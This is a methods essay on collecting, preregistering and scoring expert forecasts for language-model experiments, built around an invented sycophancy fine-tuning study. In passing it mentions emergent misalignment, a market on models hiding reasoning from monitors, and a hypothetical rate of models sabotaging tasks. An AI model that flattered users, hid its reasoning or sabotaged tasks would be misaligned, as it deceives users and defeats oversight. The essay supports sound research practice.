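Another method is to pay a fixed sum to anyone whose number lands close enough to the result. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI sycophancy and decision-making*, did this with a lottery that covered 2% of their forecasters. The method is easy to explain but poorly suited to experiments on language models. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that the flattery training leaves the rate of endorsed claims at 4% and a 20% chance that it raises the rate to 40%. The forecaster is most likely to win by answering 4%, which leaves the possibility of a large effect unrecorded.

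It is unclear how much payment improves forecasts. The platform's paid panel is more accurate than other forecasters, but its members also applied to join, so payment may not explain the difference. For specialists, a modest payment may matter less than feedback. In *Emerging benefits and insights from a year of forecasting*, Hoeberling says the platform shows forecasters their answers next to the average forecast and the result, which she considers an added incentive.

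Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to predict that a senior colleague's theory will fail. The Social Science Prediction Platform never gives a survey's owner the names or email addresses of respondents, though according to its guide, their other answers could still identify them. Among specialists in language model behavior, an employer and a job title might be enough to identify someone. But if forecasters are completely anonymous, the team can't track each one's accuracy across experiments. Someone outside the team can solve this by giving each forecaster a permanent code and keeping the list of names. Researchers who hold rival theories are an exception, because they ought to make their predictions publicly.

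By default, the platform's surveys end with questions about confidence, earlier research on the topic and in the setting, and any comments. A survey about an experiment on a model should also ask for a reason, in a sentence or two, immediately after each main forecast. One forecaster might expect a rate of 40% because the model will become a people pleaser, and another because fine-tuning damages what the model knows. If the rate is 40%, both will score well, but the neutral questions about antibiotics and colds can show whose reason was right.

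### Screening, and the experimenters' own forecasts

The survey should ask whether the respondent has seen or heard any result from this experiment, and whether they know of a similar one. It is best to ask this after the forecasts, so that the question does not hint beforehand that results are already known, and to promise payment whatever the answer. The team decides in advance to exclude people who know the result. People who know of a similar experiment stay in, because specialists are supposed to know the literature, but the team also reports their forecasts separately.

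A forecaster with the training data and an open model could repeat the flattery experiment in an afternoon before predicting its result, which nobody could do with a field trial in Pakistan. Showing forecasters ten sample replies instead of all 2,000 lets them judge what the data are like without giving them enough to run the training. The survey should ask forecasters not to run the experiment, and it should also ask whether they did.

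The experimenters should answer the same questions as everyone else, separately, and before they read anyone else's answers. They should also wait until the study is finished to read those answers. If the team learns that outsiders expect a rate of 30% and then measures 6%, it may suspect the judge model and look for errors, when it would have accepted a result of 28% without checking. The platform lets researchers delay the release of the forecasts and records when they were released, so that, as Hoeberling explains, researchers can prove they had not seen the forecasts while running the study.

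Researchers sometimes have good reason to look at the forecasts earlier. McKenzie and Miguel point out that if nearly everyone expects no effect, researchers who find out in time can strengthen the intervention or enlarge the sample. A team that changes its design because of the forecasts should say so and collect new forecasts for the new design.

### Where to record the forecasts

The channels differ mainly in what they preserve and in whether forecasters can see each other's answers.

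| Channel | What it records | Who can see the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Social Science Prediction Platform | Each answer, and the dates of collection and release | The researchers, from a date they choose |
| Metaculus | Probabilities over time and a combined community forecast | The public sees the combined forecast |
| Manifold | Trades and the resulting price | Everyone, as trading goes on |
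| Forum comments | Dated statements, often with reasons | Everyone, at once |
| Private log | Whatever the team writes down | The team |

To post a study on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a researcher builds the survey in Qualtrics, a commercial survey program, and uploads the file. The researcher fills in a form stating when the survey closes, whether data already exist, whether they have preregistered or will preregister the main outcomes, and when the team expects to know the results. They then select the key questions, supply a list of people to invite, and wait for the staff to approve the project. The survey can be open to invited people, to anyone with an account, or to the public.

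By 2026 the Social Science Prediction Platform listed 150 studies and 76,313 predictions. Most of its forecasters specialize in fields other than language models. According to Hoeberling, 64% of the people who made predictions in the first ten months were economists and 16% were psychologists. To get around this, a team can duplicate its survey on the platform, send one copy to a list of model researchers, leave the other open to the panel, and compare the two groups.

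The platform has hosted at least one survey about how language models behave. In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (2026) asked for forecasts of the results of a study that compares people with LLMs by eliciting full belief distributions from both and checking whether they are too narrow. The survey took five minutes, and Moore opened it to people without an account. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey is related, but it is about how AI affects people's decisions.

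Metaculus is a public forecasting site where people enter probabilities and can revise them. Its questions about AI usually concern benchmark scores, product releases or laws, whose outcomes anyone can check. Resolving a question about one team's fine-tuned model would depend on that team to publish the result honestly and on time. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. People buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability.

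Manifold's *By what date will encoded reasoning via alien reasoning be demonstrated* is a market attached to a research paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Traders bet on when someone will show that a leading model reasons in concepts that human experts cannot follow, although the text looks normal. They are predicting a date rather than the result of a planned experiment, and the market had only two traders. In any market, someone who has heard the result also has an incentive to trade on it, which makes the price more accurate but unreliable as a record of what outsiders expected.

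Researchers have used forum posts more often for questions about particular experiments, as TurnTrout did with the questionnaire on the maze-solving network. Comments are dated, and people tend to explain their answers and object to bad questions. But later commenters read the earlier comments, and most forums let people edit their posts. People posting informally are also tempted to make predictions that can't be wrong. For example, *megasilverfist's shortform* lists planned fine-tuning experiments and includes the hypothesis that steering vectors (adjustments to a model's internal activity that change its behavior) learned from misaligned models "may allow us to generate alignment vectors". No result would contradict this because of the word "may", a problem that stating a probability would have fixed.

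Researchers can use a private log to record early hunches that they would not post publicly. To let readers check the log later, the team can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string computed from the contents that reveals nothing about them but would change if anyone altered a word. When the team releases the file, readers can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The team could have hashed several files with different predictions, so it is better to publish the hash somewhere that would show all of the team's hashes.

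### Prediction markets compared with surveys

Markets take more effort to run than surveys, and there is little evidence that the extra effort is justified. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers forecast whether 103 published findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments. Participants first gave their probabilities in a private survey, then traded contracts for ten days to two weeks using tokens convertible into money.

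If a forecast of 50% or more counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right for 73% of the findings and the surveys for 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The markets' forecasts were closer on average to the outcome (0 or 1), with an error of 0.384 against 0.423 for the surveys. This was mostly because market prices were more extreme than survey averages. When Gordon and colleagues replaced the survey average with the share of people who thought a finding would replicate, the error fell to 0.39, almost the same as the markets'.

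Forecasts from both methods were too optimistic, averaging 63% in the markets and 61% in the surveys, while only 49% of the findings replicated. Forecasts of failure were more reliable than forecasts of success. Of the 22 findings that survey respondents expected to fail, 20 did, but so did 33 of the 81 that they expected to replicate.

Later work also found little difference between prediction markets and surveys. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports a correlation of 0.90 between market prices and average survey answers across 41 findings. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports that surveys classified 72% of claims correctly and final market prices 69%. The small gain in Gordon and colleagues' data may not be due to the market, since participants also had days of extra time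 to think by the end of trading. For a single experiment on a model, with perhaps 30 willing forecasters, a survey is the better choice.

### Whether this carries over to language models

People who forecast replications have a lot of evidence to use, because somebody has already run the experiment once. In Gordon and colleagues' data, findings with strong original evidence (a p-value of 0.005 or lower, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a result) replicated about 74% of the time, and the others 28%. In the COVID-19 study, the markets' starting prices, which the researchers set from the original p-values alone, classified 76% of the claims correctly, more than the final prices did after trading.

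In Viganola and colleagues' study, 39 forecasters predicted whether new experiments would support 22 hypotheses. The hypotheses came from existing theories, but there were no earlier results to consult. On average, forecasters gave the hypotheses a 54% chance in the survey and 58% in the market, but the data supported only six. Neither set of forecasts had a statistically significant correlation with the outcomes. The largest effect was 2.57 standard deviations, and the survey's average forecast for it was 0.13. Twenty-two hypotheses is a small sample, though, and forecasters have done better on other new studies. Viganola and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.71.

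Forecasters seem to have had no precedent for emergent misalignment, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* notes that a preregistered survey of experts failed to predict it. Forecasters who are asked about fine-tuning on another narrow, harmful dataset can now compare it with that result. The comparison may still mislead them if the next model is larger or was trained differently.

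Forecasts about fine-tuning may instead be too low. Social scientists usually forecast an effect that the experimenter is trying to produce, such as more HIV tests after home visits, and they overestimate it. Many of the interesting questions about fine-tuning concern unintended side effects, where the natural mistake is to expect no effect. Halving those forecasts because social scientists overestimate would make them less accurate. The finding that field expertise doesn't help may not carry over either, because it comes mostly from studies of people, and every forecaster has a lifetime of experience with people. Few people have watched a model change during fine-tuning, and those who have may well forecast better.

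Researchers on language models could settle these questions faster than economists did. A field trial may take years to resolve one set of forecasts, while a laboratory can train and test dozens of models in a month. If the laboratory asked the same 30 people to predict each result beforehand, it would soon learn whose predictions to trust and whether the group tends to expect too much or too little.

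## Registering the hypotheses and the experimental plan

A forecast means little if the team can change the experiment after collecting it. Suppose 40 specialists expect the flattery-trained model to endorse about 6% of the false claims, and it endorses 5%. The disappointed team looks for faults in its design and thinks some of the 500 messages are too blunt, so it rewrites them to mention the false claim only in passing. The team also raises the temperature, which makes the model's answers more varied, and tells the judge model to count answers that go along with a claim without repeating it. The rate is now 19%, and the team reports an effect that specialists failed to foresee. The team could defend each change, but the specialists' forecasts were for the original experiment.

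A resolution rule could not stop this team from choosing between two experiments after seeing both results, because it fixes only how to read each result. To prevent that, the team has to preregister its whole plan before collecting data.

### How far the choices can move a result

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran one simple experiment in 2,430 ways to test whether irrelevant numbers anchor language models' estimates as they do people's. The versions combined nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Each combination gave an anchoring index, which is 0 if the anchor has no effect and positive if estimates move toward it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

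The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning that their estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all had scores similar to people's and truthfully report that the finding held across all three, which would sound like a robustness check.

Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and takes no position on whether models anchor. Some of the spread is probably harmless, since near and distant anchors may affect people differently too, and a single combination can give an extreme score by chance. But a reader who sees one result out of 2,430 cannot tell which part of the range it came from. Chance alone can mislead a team that keeps trying variations. If a test gives a false positive 5% of the time, a team that tries 14 unrelated variations has about an even chance of getting at least one false positive.

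This kind of searching is a bigger problem for experiments on models than for most other research, because researchers can write many different prompts and test each one cheaply. Psychologists also have many ways to run a study, but each one takes money and weeks of recruitment. Engineers who compare models on a standard benchmark can rerun it for almost nothing, but the test questions are the same for everyone.

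### What goes into the plan

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for these experiments. The flattery team might fill it in as follows.

| Item | The flattery team's entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact file of the open model before training, identified by its hash, and the training settings for versions A, B, C and the control |
| Settings | Temperature 1, at most 600 tokens (word pieces) per answer, one answer per message, one retry after a technical failure |
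| Prompts | The full text of the 500 messages, the neutral questions and all the training replies |
| Judge | The judge model's dated version, its full instructions, and the name of the person who decides borderline cases |
| Exclusions | None; a refusal counts as not endorsing the claim, and a person grades any answer that the judge cannot |
| Pilot history | Two earlier drafts of the judge's instructions; one measurement of the untrained model (4%); no training runs |
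| Confirmatory analysis | The endorsement rate of version A, and its difference from the control, with 95% intervals |
| Exploratory analysis | Reply length, refusals, and anything the team notices later |

A name such as "GPT-4" is too vague for the first row because it covers several versions. For a model used over the internet, Vaccaro asks for the full identifier and the date of access, since the company can change the model without changing its name. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites measurements showing that GPT-4's performance on several tasks shifted substantially between March and June 2023. If the model's weights are public, the plan should also note any quantization (rounding the weights to save memory).

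The settings include limits on length, time and retries, which can affect the result. A team that resends a message whenever the model refuses, until it complies, will record a higher compliance rate. The plan also needs to state the number of answers to collect, whatever the temperature. Even a temperature of 0, which makes a model pick its most likely next word each time, does not guarantee identical answers, as Lin points out.

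Vaccaro wants the prompts registered word for word because small changes in wording or layout can change what a model does. Lin mentions moral judgments that changed when the option labels went from "Case 1" to "(A)". A summary such as "we asked the model for advice based on a false claim" would let the flattery team rewrite all 500 messages.

Excluding refusals can change whether a result crosses a threshold. Suppose the trained model refuses to answer 60 of the 500 messages and endorses the claim in 66 of the rest. Over all 500 messages, the rate is 13.2%, which is below the 14% threshold that the team gave its forecasters. If the team drops the refusals, the rate is 66 out of 440, or 15%, which is above the threshold. Either rule is reasonable, so the team should choose one before it knows which would put the result above the threshold.

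Researchers use the pilot history to disclose how many prompt versions they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is not necessarily wrong, as Vaccaro says, but the researcher may have chosen that prompt because it gave the expected answer. Forecasters should see the pilot history too, although the team must weigh this against the hint it gives them about the results.

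The last two rows separate confirmatory analyses, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for new hypotheses. For confirmatory analyses, the plan specifies the outcome, the statistical method and the rule for drawing a conclusion. Lin recommends limiting these analyses to one or a few comparisons and correcting for their number, for example by Holm's method. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and the researcher stops at the first that fails. Vaccaro notes that researchers can just as well register an estimate with an interval as a significance test, and that the estimate is easier to compare with a numerical forecast.

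If the team wants to show that its finding holds for other models or wordings, it lists all the ones it will test beforehand and reports the result for each. A finding that holds for three out of three models is much better evidence than one that holds for three out of six, and readers can only tell which they are looking at if the team made the list first. The team can also register a large set of combinations, like the 2,430, together with a rule for summarizing the results.

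### Registering in stages

Researchers need to try prompts on a model to write good ones, so a plan that forbade all testing would be useless. One solution is to register rules for how the pilot results will change the experiment. Vaccaro gives the example of a test whose difficulty is unknown. If the model's accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, the researchers will give it 500 more tokens of context, and if it is above 90%, they will switch to harder questions from a backup set.

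Lin suggests registering twice. The first registration covers how the team will develop the instrument (the prompts and the grading) and which checks it has to pass. The flattery team would state how many drafts of the messages it will try and how well the judge must agree with human graders. It might also adopt a stopping rule like the one Lin suggests, repeating a questionnaire until the 95% interval for the mean score is within 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Once the instrument has passed, the team registers the final protocol before collecting any data for the main experiment. The best time to collect forecasts is between the second registration and the first training run, because forecasters can then read the plan the team will follow.

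### Cheap pilots and the next model

Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that if an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro answers that low costs make registration more necessary, because cost used to limit how much researchers could search. Vaccaro compares these experiments to meta-analyses, which combine published studies. Reanalyzing old papers costs almost nothing, yet researchers now widely endorse registering meta-analyses.

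This shows that registration is worth having, but not that it stops researchers from running a study first and registering the version that worked. Vaccaro's template includes a statement that data collection has not begun, but a researcher can sign it falsely. Lying on a dated public record is riskier for the researcher than saying nothing, especially if they also have to publish the raw outputs, but readers still have to trust the researcher.

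Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a method that requires less trust. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Under their protocol, researchers first tune prompts and settings on existing models as freely as they like. They then register the finished plan, with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model a company releases. The release date is public, and nobody outside that company could have searched for a favorable prompt on the model before then.

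The rule for selecting models must be clear enough that an outsider can tell whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues advise naming the model families, setting limits such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and stating what happens if a new family appears. The plan also needs a threshold for dropping a model and moving to the next one, which Thomas and colleagues set at more than 50% unusable answers in their own study.

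Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by a person or an AI. The reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct share of AI reviews was 0%. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories about half the time. The researchers then acted as a dishonest researcher who wants to find many AI reviews, or a diet that works. They tried 11 configurations, some with leading instructions and some with unusual settings, on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the later day to have fewer calories in at least 53% of the pairs.

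Most hacks failed on the next model released. In the review task, 17 of 23 failed (73.9%), as did 32 of 44 in the diet task (72.7%). Fourteen of the models were already available when Thomas and colleagues registered their own plan on March 25, 2026. The first qualifying release, xAI's Grok 4.20, came six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the model released before it failed on Grok 4.20.

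Those percentages depend a good deal on the low thresholds. In the diet task, about a quarter of all usable combinations of model and configuration reached 53%, and a configuration that had reached it on one model reached it on the next about equally often. So a hack on one model gave the dishonest researcher almost no advantage on the next, as the protocol intends. But the similar rates also mean that many of the "hacks" were probably chance, and only two of the 44 reached the 59% that a significance test would require. The review task is a better test of whether real hacks carry over. Only about 12% of all combinations there reached the threshold, compared with 26% (6 of 23) of those whose configuration had reached it on the previous model. Some bias did carry over, though six cases are few.

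The protocol did not hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the later day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. The protocol does require researchers to wait for the next model, and the median wait would have been about ten days for someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026. Waiting for a newer model without registering first gives little protection, since at least one of the 11 configurations could hack four of the six models released after the registration.

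A dishonest researcher can still try to get around registration. They can register the configuration that has hacked the most models so far, although at least 60% of hacks failed under that strategy. They can also register many plans privately and publish only the one that succeeds. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public repository for research plans and data, makes registrations public after a set period. A researcher who varied the plans enough would avoid detection under both policies.

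The flattery team faces a further difficulty because it is studying the model itself, whereas Thomas and colleagues use the model as a measuring instrument, and the truth about their reviews is the same whichever model reads them. If the next model does not become sycophantic, the first result may have been a fluke or the two models may really differ. The team could run the registered plan on both models and report both results. It also needs a model it can fine-tune, which limits the choice to models with public weights or a fine-tuning service and may lengthen the wait. Forecasters need the starting rate, which nobody can know for an unreleased model, but the team can measure it on the day of release, send it to the forecasters, and begin training once they have answered.

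### Freezing the record

In practice, a team that wants readers to be able to check its record can work in this order:

1. Write the analysis code and run it on invented answers, so that errors show up before there are any results to protect.
2. Put the plan, prompts, training data, judge instructions and code into a single compressed file, and compute its hash. Most computers have a built-in command for SHA-256, a standard kind of hash.
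3. Deposit the plan and the hash in a registry that dates every entry, such as OSF or AsPredicted. Keep the entry private until the forecasts are in, because the hypotheses tell forecasters what the team hopes to find.
4. Collect the forecasts, then run the experiment. Save every prompt exactly as sent and every answer before any software has processed it, with the time and the model version.
5. From the day of the deposit, keep a list of deviations. For each one, give the date, the change, the reason, and whether the team had seen any data.
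6. Publish the compressed file with the results.

Publishing code at the end does not replace the early steps. Vaccaro points out that shared code lets others repeat the reported analysis but does not reveal the versions the researcher tried and abandoned.

Almost every project will need the list of deviations. For example, the team may find that a tenth of its messages contain a claim that is actually true. When the analysis changes, Lin's rule is that researchers explain the change and report both versions, as with a changed resolution rule. In *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) surveyed 519 experimental economists. Most thought researchers should be free to deviate as much as they want if they document and justify the changes, and 80% wanted papers to state clearly which studies and treatments were preregistered.

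Imai and colleagues' own paper is a good model of how to report results against a registered plan. They registered their survey but not their count of preregistered papers in 19 economics journals. In the paper, they report the result of every registered hypothesis under its label from the plan and list where each result appears. They label every test that was not in the plan "unregistered exploratory".

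A preregistration protects readers only if someone checks it. In the survey, 70% of respondents said they check preregistration documents at least some of the time when they review a paper, but they disagreed about whose responsibility this is. The 70% is self-reported, so the true figure may be lower. A one-page table pairing each registered hypothesis with its result would make the check quick enough for reviewers to do.

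### Which experiments enter the record

A team can follow all these steps for each experiment and still mislead readers through its choice of which experiments to collect forecasts for. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes models 20 times in a year, and specialists would have forecast 17 of the results quite well and missed three badly. If the laboratory asks for forecasts only after getting a startling result, it will run three surveys and report three failures. Readers will conclude that specialists cannot predict the results of fine-tuning, when they would have been right 85% of the time. The survey on emergent misalignment, in which experts failed to predict the result, is open to this doubt because it concerned one of the most surprising results in the field.

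Selective publication can also make forecasters look more accurate than they are. A company that wants to show how well it understands its models could publish only the predictions that came true.

A team can fix both problems by registering every experiment in a series before running it and reporting every outcome, including dull results and abandoned runs. The American Economic Association's registry for randomized trials, which opened in 2013, was meant to track withdrawn trials as well as finished ones. Numbering the entries helps readers notice missing experiments. If the team can't survey forecasters about every experiment, it can randomly choose which ones to ask about before training, and the sample will still be representative.

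Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, gives a public example of forecasts made before expensive training runs. Marin trained a series of small models with increasing amounts of computation and fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates computation to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. According to the page for one of these models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a preregistered forecast from this law was within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest model in the series, which had 25 billion parameters. The forecast required 300 times less computation than training that model.

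In May 2026 the team reported on a larger model of a different design, with 129 billion parameters, of which it uses 16 billion at a time. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the loss registered before launch as 2.252, and the finished run reached a lower loss. Although a lower loss is good news, the difference is still a forecasting error. Its size matters, and so does the range the forecasters would have given, because without a range nobody can tell whether the result should have surprised them.

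These forecasts were more convincing than a plan for an experiment that takes an afternoon, because a training run of that size takes weeks and the team cannot quietly repeat it until the number fits. Loss is also unusually predictable. According to Marin's page, the smaller models' accuracy on benchmarks stays near chance while the probabilities they assign to correct answers improve smoothly, so the team fits its law to the probabilities. No comparable law exists for what a model will do after fine-tuning on flattery. But a team with access to a model's probabilities could similarly forecast the probability of the sycophantic answer, which may shift well before the model's answer changes.

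Readers need the rest of Marin's record to judge how often its forecasts are good, because two good forecasts are too few. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists some of the project's experiments with their conclusions, and one note includes "a loose end" that the team should pursue. Many entries refer to a numbered GitHub issue, so readers can also look up the issues numbered in between.

### Exploration and theory

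Economists have had longer than AI researchers to learn the drawbacks of preregistration. In Imai and colleagues' survey, 86% had preregistered at least one study, and about two-thirds viewed the practice favorably. Their main reasons for not preregistering were the time it takes and the need to explore the data, and a significant share expected it to reduce creativity and the amount of research. More than three-quarters wanted professional associations to issue guidelines, but fewer than a quarter wanted preregistration to be compulsory.

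Vaccaro answers the worry about exploration by pointing out that researchers can still explore and report whatever they find, as long as they label it exploratory. This answer is stronger for experiments on models than for experiments on people. A psychologist who finds an odd result may need months to recruit new participants and confirm it. Someone who notices on Monday that a model also invents citations when flattered can write new prompts, register a test on Tuesday, and have the answer by Wednesday. Quick experiments make it easy to cheat, but they also make it easy to confirm a discovery honestly. The burden of registering falls mainly on people who are still exploring and have no hypothesis worth registering yet, and a note in a private log is enough for them.

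Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, according to research that Vaccaro cites. This is some evidence that preregistration limits selective reporting, although researchers who preregister may also choose different kinds of hypotheses to test.

Imai and colleagues list Szollosi and colleagues (2020) among the critics who consider preregistration poorly suited to strengthening a study's theoretical basis. This criticism is fair, particularly for psychological theories of model behavior. Suppose a team registers the hypothesis that training on flattery will make a model more sycophantic, cites the persona selection model as the reason, and turns out to be right. The plan was honest and the result is sound, but common sense and almost any theory would have led to the same prediction. If the sycophancy rate had stayed at 4%, a supporter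 of the theory could have explained this by saying that a good salesperson flatters customers without believing what they say. Registration would have kept the team from changing its hypothesis, but it would not have kept supporters from reconciling the theory with either result.

Next to each hypothesis in the plan, a team can write down how the prediction follows from the theory, which rival theory predicts something else, and which result would count against the theory the team favors. In the flattery experiment, a supporter of the persona selection model can commit to how the neutral replies, versions A and B, and the instructed version C will rank. Someone who thinks that flattery on request is no sign of a flatterer's character should register that version C will show a much smaller rise than version A. If the supporter cannot derive any such prediction, the team learns before spending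 anything on training that the experiment will not test the theory.

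## Scoring forecasts against the results

The invented team trains its models and counts the answers. Version A, trained on replies that compliment customers, endorses the false claim in 100 of 500 answers, up from 4% to 20%. Version B, trained to tell customers that their complaints are justified, reaches 13%. Version C, whose training prompts openly asked for flattery, reaches 7%, and the control model reaches 5%. Under the team's resolution rules, version A's rate rose by at least 10 percentage points and version A came first.

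### Scoring a probability

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Three specialists gave probabilities of 5%, 30% and 60% to a rise of at least 10 points. The rise happened, so their scores are 0.95² = 0.90, 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.4² = 0.16. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles these numbers, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same version.

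The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The three specialists score 3.00, 1.20 and 0.51, and again lower is better. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football prediction tournaments in a university mathematics department that switched to this score, after which some players put 100% on one outcome near the end and finished on minus infinity (MacKay counts higher scores as better). The survey software should therefore refuse answers of exactly 0% or 100%.

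Both scores are strictly proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score only if they report the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when the forecaster reports p. For example, a specialist who believes 30% expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.27 for reporting 5% to seem skeptical.

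Scoring forecasts by their plain distance from the outcome can reward people for reporting more confidence than they have. Someone who believes 60% expects a distance of 0.48 if they report 60%, but a better score of 0.40 if they report 100%. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, lists the equivalent linear score among rules that are common but not proper. Gordon and colleagues used this distance to compare prediction markets with surveys, and its bias toward extreme answers may explain part of the markets' small lead.

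A prize for the best forecaster also undoes the incentive to forecast honestly, even if the scoring rule is proper. MacKay points out that people in second or third place do better by gambling on extreme answers. A bonus for passing a fixed score creates the same problem. To preserve the incentive, payments have to rise in proportion to the score, as in the scheme Viganola and colleagues used.

Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). The choice matters little for most yes-or-no questions about fine-tuning, but it matters for rare events. Suppose the true chance that a model sabotages a task is 0.1%, and two forecasters say 0.01% and 0.19%. They are equally far off and expect the same Brier score, but in expectation the logarithmic score penalizes the lower forecast's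 error more than five times as heavily. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests the Brier score for cases where overconfidence is less dangerous, which is a reason to avoid the Brier score for rare, serious failures.

The Brier and logarithmic scores can also rank forecasters differently when a question has more than two answers. Suppose two specialists predicted which version would come first, and version A did. One had given 50% to A, 20% to B, 10% to C and 20% to "no clear winner", and the other had given 55% to A and 45% to B. Their Brier scores, the squared errors summed over all four answers, are 0.34 and 0.41, and lower is better on both scores. The second specialist does worse despite having given more to A, because the Brier score also depends on how people spread their probability over the wrong answers. The logarithmic score depends only on the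 probability given to the correct answer, so it puts the second specialist ahead, at 0.60 against 0.69.

### Scoring a range

For an 80% range from L to U, the interval score is the width, U − L, plus ten times any distance by which the result falls outside the range. Lower scores are better. Three other forecasters gave ranges of 0 to 10, 0 to 40 and 15 to 25 for the percentage of endorsements. The result was 20, so they scored 10 + 10 × 10 = 110, 40 and 10 respectively. The second range contained the result but scored worse than the third because it was wider.

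The factor of ten gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the range they actually believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give it as 2/α, where α is the share of results that the range should miss, here 0.2. Raising U by one point always adds one point to the penalty, but removes ten if the result lies above U. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a result above U is more than 10%, so the top of an 80% range belongs where that chance is 10%.

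The forecaster described earlier would answer 4% to win a prize for the closest guess, despite seeing a 20% chance of a rate of 40%. Under the interval score, this person has good reason to report a wide range, because the expected penalty is 10 + 0.2 × 10 × 30 = 70 for a range of 0 to 10% but only 40 for a range of 0 to 40%.

Researchers can also use the ranges to catch careless answers. An 80% range of 15 to 25 implies a 90% chance of a rate above 15%, so anyone who gives that range should also put at least 90% on the threshold question. If many people contradict themselves like this, they probably misunderstood one of the questions.

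### The averaged forecast

The average of the three specialists' probabilities is 32%, which has a Brier score of 0.47, while the mean of their individual scores is 0.52. The average forecast does better than the mean individual score whatever the outcome, because its Brier score equals that mean minus the variance of the forecasts, here 0.05. The logarithmic score has no such simple formula, but the average forecast also does better on it, at 1.15 against a mean of 1.57.

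The specialist who said 60% still did better than the average, but nobody knew beforehand which specialist that would be. This is the main argument for averaging. The formula also shows that averaging doesn't help when all the forecasts are the same. If all three specialists had said 5%, the variance would be zero and the average would score 0.90, the same as each specialist.

### Baselines and skill

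Whether a Brier score of 0.10 is good depends on the questions. If half the events happen, someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so 0.10 is good. If one in ten happens, someone who says 10% every time scores 0.09, which is better than 0.10. The usual correction is a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to a baseline's score. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that match the baseline and negative for worse ones.

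Brier's example used ten daily forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the days. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. Forecasting 30% every day would have scored 0.42, so the forecasts had a skill of 55%, the percentage by which they reduced that baseline score. But a forecaster could not have known in advance that it would rain on three days, and would have used a long-run frequency as the baseline. If that frequency was 20%, the baseline would have scored 0.44.

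The same forecasts can look excellent or ordinary depending on the baseline. Chen and colleagues tested forecasts of whether a bad behavior would increase after fine-tuning. It increased in 22% of the test cases, and their best method scored 0.134.

| Baseline | Brier score of the baseline | Skill of the best method |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.25 | 46% |
| 25% every time, the base rate in earlier training runs | about 0.17 | 23% |
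| The base rate of that particular behavior in earlier runs | 0.153 | 12% |

The last baseline is hard to beat because some behaviors emerge far more easily than others. But it gives every dataset the same forecast for a given behavior, so it can't help a developer choose between two datasets. A forecaster who beats it only slightly may still provide the only information that helps with that choice.

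For numerical estimates, the natural baseline is a forecast of no change. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models to forecast how a change to a training recipe would affect results on 24 public datasets. Given a plain description, the models' forecasts missed by 0.0837 on average, on a scale of prediction quality, while forecasting zero every time missed by 0.0834. The models got the direction of the change right 63.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for always predicting an improvement.

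One dataset, on Brazilian houses, accounted for 6 of the 144 cases but 37% of the total error. Without it, the models beat the zero forecast by about 7%. Average errors and interval scores are in the units of the outcome, so one question with large numbers can dominate the total. Computing skill for each experiment and then comparing the experiments is safer.

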